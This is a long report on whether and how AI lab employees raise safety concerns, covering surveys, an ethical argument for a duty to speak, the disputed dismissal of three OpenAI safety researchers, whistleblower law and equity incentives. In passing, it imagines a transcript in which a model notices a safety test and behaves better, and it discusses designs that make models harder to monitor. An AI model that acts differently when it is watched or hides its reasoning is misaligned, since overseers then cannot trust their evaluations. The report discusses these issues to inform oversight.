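Dissatisfaction is still common. In a 2024 survey by researchers in Oslo, over half of the 421 developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). The interview study *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes "ethical fatigue" among people who keep raising concerns about fairness at companies that reward speed.

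The best recent sample of frontier lab staff comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 people, including seven current and four former researchers at frontier labs, about the prospect that AI systems will take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. All the lab researchers said that people regularly discussed this at work and that the company encouraged it. One was impressed that leaders "talk openly" about the worries and bring them up themselves. Another said that in universities, by contrast, "you can't talk about this, or we'll, lose funding or something". A PhD student thought that academics who raised the subject risked looking like crackpots.

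The norm against seeming alarmist depends heavily on a researcher's colleagues. These accounts seem to conflict with Connor Leahy's claim that lab workers long kept quiet for fear of looking alarmist. Both could be right, since Field and colleagues asked about a general danger, not about disagreement with an employer. A researcher may be comfortable discussing the loss of human control with her boss but still find it awkward to tell him that a launch should be delayed.

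The sample may also be biased, because only 25 of 182 invited researchers took part, and people who take these dangers seriously may be more likely both to join a lab and to accept such an interview. The interviews took place a year before OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The earlier *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) is less reassuring. In it, someone who co-wrote a report commissioned by the US government said that the level of concern "is difficult to overstate".

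AIWI has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, xAI and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns, and AIWI has promised a report. Participation is voluntary, so the survey will be better at identifying barriers than at estimating how many people face them.

### The argument for a duty to speak

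Norms describe what colleagues expect, and colleagues can expect too little. Some people argue that AI researchers have a moral duty to speak up about danger whatever the custom at their lab. The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers know things about the danger that other people don't.
2. The possible harm is grave.
3. Speaking could reduce it.
4. The cost of speaking is bearable.

It resembles the philosopher Peter Singer's case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. If a passer-by can save the child and would only get their clothes wet, they ought to do it.

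The easiest premise to defend about lab staff as a group is that they have special knowledge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most of what outsiders learn about developers' practices is information the developers chose to disclose. The gap between what staff and outsiders know may grow. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. But any one employee may have only part of the knowledge that the staff have collectively.

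Fortune (2026) reports that the typical respondent in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. These are guesses, and many serious researchers would give much lower numbers, but even a 0.5 percent chance would be a grave risk. It is harder to judge whether a particular concern has anything to do with that risk. If every slight irregularity counted as a possible catastrophe, staff would have a duty to raise alarms constantly, and people would stop listening.

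Whether speaking up could reduce the harm depends on what the speaker wants and whom she tells. The crane flaw got fixed, but nobody at the payday lender was going to close the company. In the 1980s, the philosopher Richard De George made this a condition of the duty to go public. In his account, an employee may blow the whistle if the harm is serious and she has tried her superior and the other internal routes. She is obliged to only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think going public will bring about the change.

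Michael Davis objected in 1996 that whistleblowers often fail to prevent harm, so preventing it can't be the main source of their duty. He based the duty on complicity, meaning that a person should speak up when her own work would otherwise contribute to a serious wrong. On this view, a researcher who helped train a dangerous model may have to speak up even if she doesn't expect to prevent the harm, while an office cleaner who saw the model's test results would not be complicit. That seems right about the researcher, but the cleaner should also speak up if a single phone call could prevent a disaster.

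The argument that engineers have a duty to speak up is weakest on the personal risk involved. The engineer who reported the crane flaw told Widder and colleagues that developers could find work even in the 2008 crash, and "that's why we have a responsibility to be sticks in the mud about ethics". Yet he also described vomiting in the car park before work because of what his employer wanted him to do, and said his parents had promised he wouldn't end up homeless. Someone on a work visa, who may have to leave the country if she can't quickly find another job, takes a much greater risk. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed thought that workers from marginalised groups also risked more by speaking up, and often cited Gebru.

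A uniform duty to speak up would therefore demand the most from the people with the least protection. One answer is to let the duty vary with how much each person can reasonably risk. Colleagues can also change how risky it is to speak up. A senior researcher who says in a meeting that he shares a junior colleague's worry makes it much safer for her to continue, so he may have a duty to back her up even if he would not have raised the matter himself.

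### A junior engineer with one odd transcript

An engineer in her second month at a lab, on a work visa, might read a transcript in which the model appears to detect that it is in a safety test and behaves better as a result. This could be a serious problem or a logging bug, and someone on another team may already have explained it.

She has no duty to go public, because she lacks the evidence that De George's test requires and hasn't yet raised her concern with anyone inside the company. A public accusation could also be wrong, which is the danger the ACM warns about. It is less clear whether she should say anything at all, since the most likely explanation is harmless.

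Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model is cheating on its safety tests, and that a transcript like hers is five times as likely to turn up if it is cheating than if it isn't. Reading the transcript should raise her estimate to about 5 percent, which is too low to justify stopping a launch. But suppose a security engineer and a product tester have each noticed something equally telling, and the three signs are independent. Someone who knew about all three should put the chance at about 56 percent. If each of them waits for a strong case before speaking, nobody will be able to combine the three signs into one.

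This suggests that her partial knowledge affects what she should say more than whether she should speak. She can describe what she saw to someone who hears from several teams, explain that she doesn't know what it means, and ask to be told the answer. One ethics worker interviewed by Ali and colleagues complained about people being "not senior enough" to tell a team to abandon a launch, but the junior engineer doesn't need to do that. Once she has passed on the transcript, most of the duty falls on the person who received it, who can see more of the evidence, has more influence and risks less by speaking. Her own duty grows again if she learns that this person has buried it, because that is much more serious than the transcript.

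Even so, about 20 out of 21 such reports would be false alarms. It is reasonable to expect her to make such a report only if her colleagues treat false alarms as a normal part of the job.

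## Confidentiality, dismissal and legal protection

A junior engineer who shows an odd transcript to a colleague is doing her job. Her position is less clear if she shows it to someone at an outside organisation such as METR, even if that person is best able to interpret it, because the transcript may be both evidence of a danger and a company secret. Whether she is dissenting legitimately or breaching trust depends on what she shares, who receives it and the company's rules at the time. OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, disagree about all three.

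### From a debate about model design to three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, 2026, and later published an account of the events, which Hindustan Times republished. In 2025, before the three joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged companies to preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

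By the summer of 2026, some lab staff were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. A proposal against such designs came from Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, and Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI. Balesni then helped write a similar proposal. He says he shared it with Greenblatt only after removing company secrets, and that OpenAI had authorised the two of them to discuss it.

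OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. The company settled on a limited inquiry, with Korbak on the team that dealt with METR. METR then hired Greenblatt, an outsider already involved in the debate about designs, as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

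On September 1, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" but also worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak.

Security officers called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to read the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the three had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Indian Express reports that Korbak wrote that a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

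OpenAI initially said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On October 8 the three disputed this in a public letter to the company's safety bodies. The next day OpenAI's research leaders replied that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described.

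### What the two sides agree on

The table compares OpenAI's public statements with the researchers' letter, posts and interviews.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did it dismiss them? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information | Korbak and Balesni believe it was because of their safety work | Disputed |
| Did they share secrets with outsiders? | They mishandled sensitive information | They never shared confidential information outside the company | Disputed, and OpenAI has not said what the information was |
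| Did they use Signal? | Yes, without approval, but this was not the only reason | Yes, and disappearing messages are a normal precaution | Undisputed, but not how much it counted |
| Who leaked to The Information? | It has not publicly named a source | Not them, and Greenblatt denies it too | Unknown |
| Did Wang have access to an executive's email? | Yes, and the access itself was not a problem | Yes, for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it | Undisputed, but not what OpenAI objected to |
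| Were the rules clear? | Yes | They followed the norms of the time, while policies for the investigation were still taking shape | Disputed |
| Did they get written reasons? | It generally keeps employment matters private | No | OpenAI has published no detailed findings |

The reported reasons for the dismissals are hard to reconcile. Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR. But the company described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). These accounts may be compatible, since the three people could have broken different rules, but they give remaining staff little idea of what to avoid.

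Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she opened one sensitive message by mistake, told the executive within minutes and did not share its contents. If OpenAI had no problem with her access, it must have objected to something else, but it hasn't said what.

The researchers' account is more detailed and therefore easier to disprove, which counts slightly in its favour. But they are describing their own conduct and could leave things out. OpenAI has ordinary reasons to say little about former employees, including their privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. It could ask the three to consent to publication, or let an independent lawyer read the file and report whether the evidence supports the charge. The public could then learn whether there was a serious breach without learning the secret.

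The best way to judge whether OpenAI used the Signal chats as a pretext would be to look at how it treats employees who don't criticise it. The chats would look like an excuse if many other employees discussed work in disappearing messages and kept their jobs, but OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if it had also dismissed uncritical staff for doing so.

Wang also says the three were not the first people OpenAI pushed out in suspicious circumstances. A list of dismissed critics is weak evidence of retaliation by itself, because some critics will lose their jobs for ordinary reasons. If OpenAI dismissed 1 percent of its staff each year for breaking rules, about four of the 394 employees who signed the 2026 petition on the pace of AI would lose their jobs within a year, even if nobody held the petition against them. It is more striking that three prominent safety researchers lost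 their jobs at the same hour, but a single investigation into contacts with one outsider could also explain the timing.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on October 29 to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and set a deadline of November 13.

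The lawmakers' letter also cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is right, the executives did give the employees a reason, but a release schedule is not a good reason to monitor models poorly.

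### Why labs keep secrets

OpenAI would be right to forbid some of the conduct it alleges, whether or not the three did it. A security team can watch for someone copying a model's weights because the files are enormous, but a leaked design is harder to detect because it may fit into a text message. Even Anthropic, which hosts a METR team in its offices, doesn't share model architecture with that team.

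Keeping a design secret can also serve safety. If a lab finds a way to make models more capable but harder to monitor, news that it works may encourage rivals to try it. Korbak and colleagues say that the story in The Information undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits, and that they therefore had no reason to leak it. This is a fair point about motive, but people can also reveal things by accident.

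Companies also need to know what information has left the company. Disappearing messages protect a researcher if someone steals her phone, but they also keep her employer from checking whether she shared a secret, and her from proving that she didn't. In an accident investigation, they destroy records that both sides may later need. OpenAI could therefore reasonably object to them in the METR work, even if they are as common in Silicon Valley as Korbak says. It could have avoided much of the problem by giving the investigators an approved encrypted channel that kept a copy of every message.

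Secrets and safety concerns are hard to separate. A rule could let staff warn that "our newest model is harder to monitor" but forbid them from explaining the design change that caused this. However, a competitor can learn even from this warning that there may be a design worth looking for. If a lab treated every such hint as confidential, its safety staff could tell outside experts almost nothing, so a lab that wants outside help has to accept some commercial risk.

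Companies should say in advance who may approve a disclosure. Balesni says he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and believed senior people supported him. OpenAI may have thought that approval to discuss a subject did not cover everything he discussed. A short written permission listing the recipient, the subject and what to leave out would have made it much easier to tell who was right.

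### How a justified dismissal can silence other staff

A dismissal has a chilling effect when other employees stop speaking up because of it. This can happen even when the dismissed person did break a rule, if her colleagues can't tell which one.

Suppose an engineer at a lab wants to consult outside experts ten times in a year, and company rules forbid two of those conversations. Each conversation is worth 10 units to her, dismissal would be a loss of 500 units, and the company catches one forbidden conversation in five. If she knows the rules, she has the eight permitted conversations and skips the other two.

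If she doesn't know the rule, each conversation has a 1 in 5 chance of being forbidden and therefore a 1 in 25 chance of ending her career at the lab. That is an expected loss of 20, twice what a conversation is worth to her, so she holds none. Before she saw a colleague lose his job, she may have expected only a warning, a loss of 5, and would then have held all ten. The dismissal stopped eight useful conversations along with the two forbidden ones, while a clear rule would have stopped only the forbidden ones.

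The numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI's statement that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes may not reassure many people. The three researchers say they acted in good faith. Unless employees know how the researchers' conduct differed from a forgivable mistake, they can't tell whether the company would forgive their own mistakes.

So far, there is little evidence of a chilling effect at OpenAI. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He probably knows people who feel this way, but he has a stake in the dispute and may hear mostly from sympathisers. OpenAI's research leaders replied that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. Forlini describes a debate inside the company and on social media about the dismissals, so at least some staff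 were still willing to discuss them.

A baseline for comparison is also hard to establish. Fortune (2024) reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the company was already having a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). If he was right, some of the silence in late 2026 may have begun long before the dismissals.

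Outside evaluators could collect better evidence by counting how many employees contacted them uninvited before and after October 1, and comparing OpenAI with a lab that had not dismissed anyone over such contacts. A fall only at OpenAI would suggest that the dismissals had deterred staff, although the new rules on who may talk to evaluators might also explain the fall. The evaluators could also ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they had decided not to raise something because of the dismissals.

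When a company dismisses someone who has raised safety concerns, the effect on colleagues depends less on its actual reasons than on whether they believe the reasons it gives. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who are campaigning for stronger protection, argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that this in itself sends a message to remaining staff. OpenAI may have been telling the truth, but colleagues who can't tell may still decide to be careful about raising concerns.

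### Aschenbrenner and Gebru

OpenAI had a similar dispute two years earlier with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company did too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He later sent it to board members, and says human resources gave him a warning for doing so.

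OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, citing a leak. He says the leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He says he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such documents was normal at the time. According to him, the company objected to a passage about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

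thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, records Aschenbrenner's claim that the company told him it was "a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo. That would make the memo a decisive cause even if the document was a real breach. thezvi concludes that this looks like retaliation if Aschenbrenner's statements are true. The condition matters, because the public has mainly his own word for what was said in the room.

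Balesni's defence in 2026 is much like Aschenbrenner's. Each man says that he removed the secrets from a document before showing it to an outside safety researcher, and that his colleagues often did the same. OpenAI may be using vague rules against its critics, or some safety researchers may keep trusting their own judgment of what is secret after the company has shown that it disagrees. Either way, OpenAI had a good reason after 2024 to write down how staff could share drafts with outsiders, and the dismissed researchers were still asking it to do so in October 2026.

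Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google in 2020 was mostly about publication. Before agreeing to Google's demands over her paper on language models, she wanted to know who had reviewed it and what they had said. She wrote that if the company would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group, criticising Google's record on diversity and advising colleagues to stop writing documents that changed nothing. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately and that parts of the email did not fit what it expected of a manager.

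Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and that Gebru's team had submitted it for review only a day before the deadline. Researchers inside and outside Google disputed that it normally enforced its review rules this way. The case raised the same problem of selective enforcement as the Signal chats, but nobody accused Gebru of leaking a secret. Google could have published the paper with a disclaimer or told her to publish her criticisms under her own name.

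The case of her colleague Margaret Mitchell is closer to those of the three OpenAI researchers. After Gebru left, Mitchell used software to search her own work messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Employees who suspect retaliation need evidence, but it usually belongs to their employer, and collecting it may give the company a valid reason to dismiss them.

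After Gebru's departure, more than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest letter. But two years later, people who worked on AI ethics were still citing her case in interviews when they explained who risked most by speaking up. A contested dismissal can therefore move some people to protest and still have a longer chilling effect on others.

### What the law protects

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what worries lab staff is legal. Sayidali and colleagues note that current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff made this complaint, among others, in a 2024 open letter. Three newer sets of rules are meant to address the gap.

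| Rules | Who is protected | What they may report | Who may receive the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered role who can investigate or correct the problem | In force since January 2026 |
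| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer | A bill before Congress |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The employer or a public authority, and in some cases the public | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

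SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. An engineer worried about biased answers or harm to a child's mental health would usually have to rely on other laws for protection.

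SB 53 also strictly limits who qualifies for protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A product engineer who sees a dangerous test result may not qualify, because handling such risks is not her job. However, an older California law protects ordinary employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. She could probably use it to report that a large developer had violated its own safety framework, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs.

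SB 53 makes it much easier for the employees it covers to prove that they were dismissed for a disclosure. The employee has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. This requirement is firmer than OpenAI's published procedure for safety concerns, which sets no deadline for a reply.

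Korbak, Balesni and Wang probably held jobs that SB 53 covers, since Korbak and Balesni worked on monitoring models and on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang helped lead work on safety cases. Their warnings to managers could count as protected disclosures only if the three researchers had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger. A warning about a particular model that could escape notice during a test would be more likely to qualify than one about a general decline in monitorability, which might not be specific enough.

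SB 53 does not protect their contacts with METR and Greenblatt, because it does not list outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports. This is true even if the employer brought METR in. The act would not help them if those contacts were the only reason for the dismissals, but if their internal warnings also contributed, OpenAI would have to meet the higher standard of proof.

SB 53 came too late to protect Aschenbrenner or Gebru. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board might have qualified for its protection if he could have connected weak security to a catastrophic risk. Gebru's paper almost certainly would not have qualified, because it dealt mainly with bias, environmental impact and misleading text, and an academic conference is not among the recipients the law lists.

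### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people and more kinds of concern. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and its sponsors include Democrats (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). His office says restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the government (*Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

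The bill covers security lapses that could let foreign entities obtain AI technology, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Aschenbrenner's memo fits that description almost exactly. The bill also covers a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, even if that failure breaks no other law. The 2026 researchers' warnings about monitoring would fit this provision better than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. An employee who proved retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

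The bill would still not protect everything the three say they did. It protects talking to Congress or to an employer, but not sending a draft to an independent researcher. It probably wouldn't cover Gebru's paper either, unless she had presented the same material to a manager as evidence of a specific danger.

Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on November 5. Unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new session, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are promising to investigate AI companies. That could make hearings on the dismissals more likely, though new committee leaders may want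 to write their own bill.

### European rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider range of people than either American measure. Once a worker shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, her employer has to prove that it acted for a justified reason unrelated to the report.

A concern about AI qualifies for protection if the worker reasonably believes that the company has broken the AI Act. This can cover a range of safety concerns, because the act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. For example, a researcher might have a breach to report if she thinks her lab released a model without properly examining whether people could monitor it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which includes a promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities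 information about such risks.

The directive can also protect someone who goes public, if they have already reported a breach and nobody acted in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers similar protection for talking to a journalist.

These rights depend heavily on where the employee works. EU countries apply the directive through their own employment laws, so a researcher at a lab's office in Dublin or Paris could use those laws to challenge her dismissal. Someone working in San Francisco under an American contract probably could not, even if she reported a breach to the EU's AI Office. If the three OpenAI researchers worked in the United States, European law would have given them little protection.

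### Taking a concern to the authorities

A worried employee in California may be safest talking to a lawyer and then to the attorney general. A 2016 federal law protects people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This would stop a lab from winning a trade secret case against her, but she would still have to rely on SB 53 or another employment law for protection against dismissal.

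Some staff test their legal protection in court. A former xAI engineer claims in a California lawsuit that the company dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. His claims remain allegations. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that it would not give a journalist, but it can also take years and discourage other labs from hiring the person who sued.

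Staff warnings may matter in lawsuits that aren't about employment. When California sued OpenAI on November 16, the attorney general's office alleged that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If two employees did tell executives months earlier that testing lacked proper monitoring, their warning could support that claim. SB 53 explicitly protects employees in covered safety roles who take such evidence to the attorney general, but they would need OpenAI's permission to take it to METR.

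## Pay, equity, careers and resources

An employee protected by SB 53 could still go without her salary and any unvested shares for as long as a court case lasts. Labs pay very well, and they also control other things researchers want, such as computing power and permission to publish. Employees can work out for themselves what they might lose by objecting, so they may stay quiet even if no manager threatens them.

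### What an employee stands to lose

Many lab staff worry more about losing shares than losing salary. A researcher with frontier lab experience who loses her job can often find another quickly, but her shares are harder to replace. Technology companies typically grant recruits shares that vest, or become theirs in instalments, over about four years. An employee who leaves or is dismissed normally keeps the shares that have vested and loses the rest. Companies also make new grants to people they want to keep, so a successful employee may always have a large sum still to vest.

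Suppose an engineer has $4 million in unvested shares and thinks objecting to a launch would add 2 percentage points to her risk of dismissal. Her expected loss is 2 percent of $4 million, or $80,000. The table shows how this loss changes with her circumstances and excludes salary and future grants.

| Her situation | Loss if dismissed | Expected loss from speaking |
|---|---|---|
| All $4 million unvested, no other offer | $4 million | $80,000 |
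| Half has vested | $2 million | $40,000 |
| All has vested | None | None |
| All unvested, but a rival would grant her $3 million | $1 million | $20,000 |
| All unvested, and a dismissal would halve her chance of the rival's grant | $2.5 million | $50,000 |

If the company's value triples while all her shares are unvested, her expected loss rises to $240,000, although nobody has changed her contract.

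People also care about how much they would have left after a loss. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to her. On that assumption, an engineer with $1 million in savings and the unvested $4 million would pay about $158,000 to avoid the 2 percent risk. A colleague with $20 million in savings and the same unvested shares would pay about $87,000, because the shares are a smaller part of her wealth.

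There is good evidence that vesting affects when people leave. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) found that turnover fell after companies granted large numbers of stock options to ordinary staff. Around the third year, turnover rose again by about as much as it had fallen, so the grants seem to have delayed departures without preventing them. The researchers used unexpected changes in the options' value to argue that the grants caused the delay.

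The evidence that shares keep people quiet is weaker. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that, among companies that had misstated their accounts, those that gave ordinary staff more stock options during the misreporting were less likely to face whistleblowing allegations. The options may have discouraged staff from speaking up, but these companies may also have differed in other ways.

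Some companies make new recruits wait months before any shares vest, which gives them a strong reason to avoid trouble. OpenAI ended this waiting period in December 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company wanted new staff to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. OpenAI was probably thinking more of ambitious projects than of criticism of launches, but the change should make both less risky for new staff.

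### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees should be able to criticise their company without risking shares that have already vested. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents largely prevented this. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from disparaging it for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Staff who refused to sign, or who signed and later disparaged the company, could lose their vested equity.

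Suppose a former employee had $4 million in vested equity and thought there was a one in four chance that OpenAI would carry out the threat. Publicly criticising the company would then have an expected cost of $1 million, more than 12 times the engineer's $80,000.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to talk about the agreement.

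On May 18, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. He may have signed them without noticing the relevant clauses, but OpenAI did put pressure on departing employees. It gave some only seven days to sign their exit agreements, and warned at least one who hesitated that refusing could affect their equity.

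Within a week of Altman's post, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms bound both sides, and said it would remove them from its standard exit papers. In June, CNBC reported that former staff would also be able to sell shares on the same terms as current staff. This mattered because OpenAI was a private company, and former staff needed to be able to sell their equity to get money from it.

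Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year before, then said that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. His account is direct evidence that money changed what someone at a lab agreed to do, but it doesn't show what he would have said otherwise or how many others signed for the same reason. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that even a very large sum doesn't persuade everyone, but he shouldn't be treated as typical, because the agreement hid who had accepted its terms.

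### Share sales and Anthropic's listing

Staff at a private company can usually sell vested shares only when the company arranges a sale. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in one such sale. Management decides when to hold these sales and how much each person may sell, which gives it some power even over people whose shares have fully vested. A planned sale can also affect staff as a group. When most of OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return in November 2023, a pending share sale gave them a financial reason to want the crisis over, though many had other reasons too.

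Anthropic's staff gained access to a public market on November 19, 2026. The day before, Anthropic (2026) had priced its initial offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81.3 billion in total. The whole company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. When the offering closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had used an option to buy another 147 million shares. That brought the offering to about $93.5 billion.

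About 5,300 Anthropic employees held a combined $232 billion in equity, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. Hill.com, which tracks the shares of private companies, estimated that about 600 employees held more than $100 million at the offering price, up to 2,800 held more than $10 million, and about 5,100 held more than $1 million, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, a Romanian summary of a CNN report. By these estimates, the median employee held around $10 million, much less than the average of almost $44 million.

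Andrew Benson, who runs Hill.com, says joining early mattered more financially than rank. A junior employee who arrived in 2023 or 2024 has probably done better than a senior one who arrived in early 2026. Some junior staff may therefore be able to risk their jobs more easily than their managers. Benson also notes that very few people left Anthropic before the listing, and thinks the money staff would have given up discouraged them from leaving. That is plausible, but people also stay because they like their work or believe in the company.

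Most of the staff can't sell everything at once. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, which draws on Business Insider, the terms are as follows:

1. On the first day of trading, employees could sell 10 percent of their shares.
2. After Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results as a listed company, early in 2027, they can sell another 35 percent.
3. After that, most must use a 10b5-1 plan, a written schedule that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They can set one up only during a five-day window around quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale.

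Anthropic's seven co-founders can't sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, citing the prospectus, reports that the first release of locked-up shares allowed both current and former employees to sell. OpenAI's old documents, by contrast, had left its former staff dependent on the company's goodwill.

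Planned stock sales could make internal debate more open. Companies worry that employees who hear bad news early will sell before the public finds out, and one way to prevent this is to tell them less. Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that the plans could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive information with staff. This is so far a prediction from someone outside the company. If it is right, a lab might be more willing to share an alarming test result with thousands of employees, since they couldn't rush to sell.

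Unsold shares can also discourage an employee from speaking publicly. An employee who holds $10 million in shares and thinks a public warning about a model would lower their price by 1 percent would expect to lose $100,000, even if nobody punished her. An internal objection wouldn't lower the price, and might protect it by preventing a disaster. Share ownership should therefore discourage public warnings more than internal ones, although this follows from the incentives and not from any study of lab staff.

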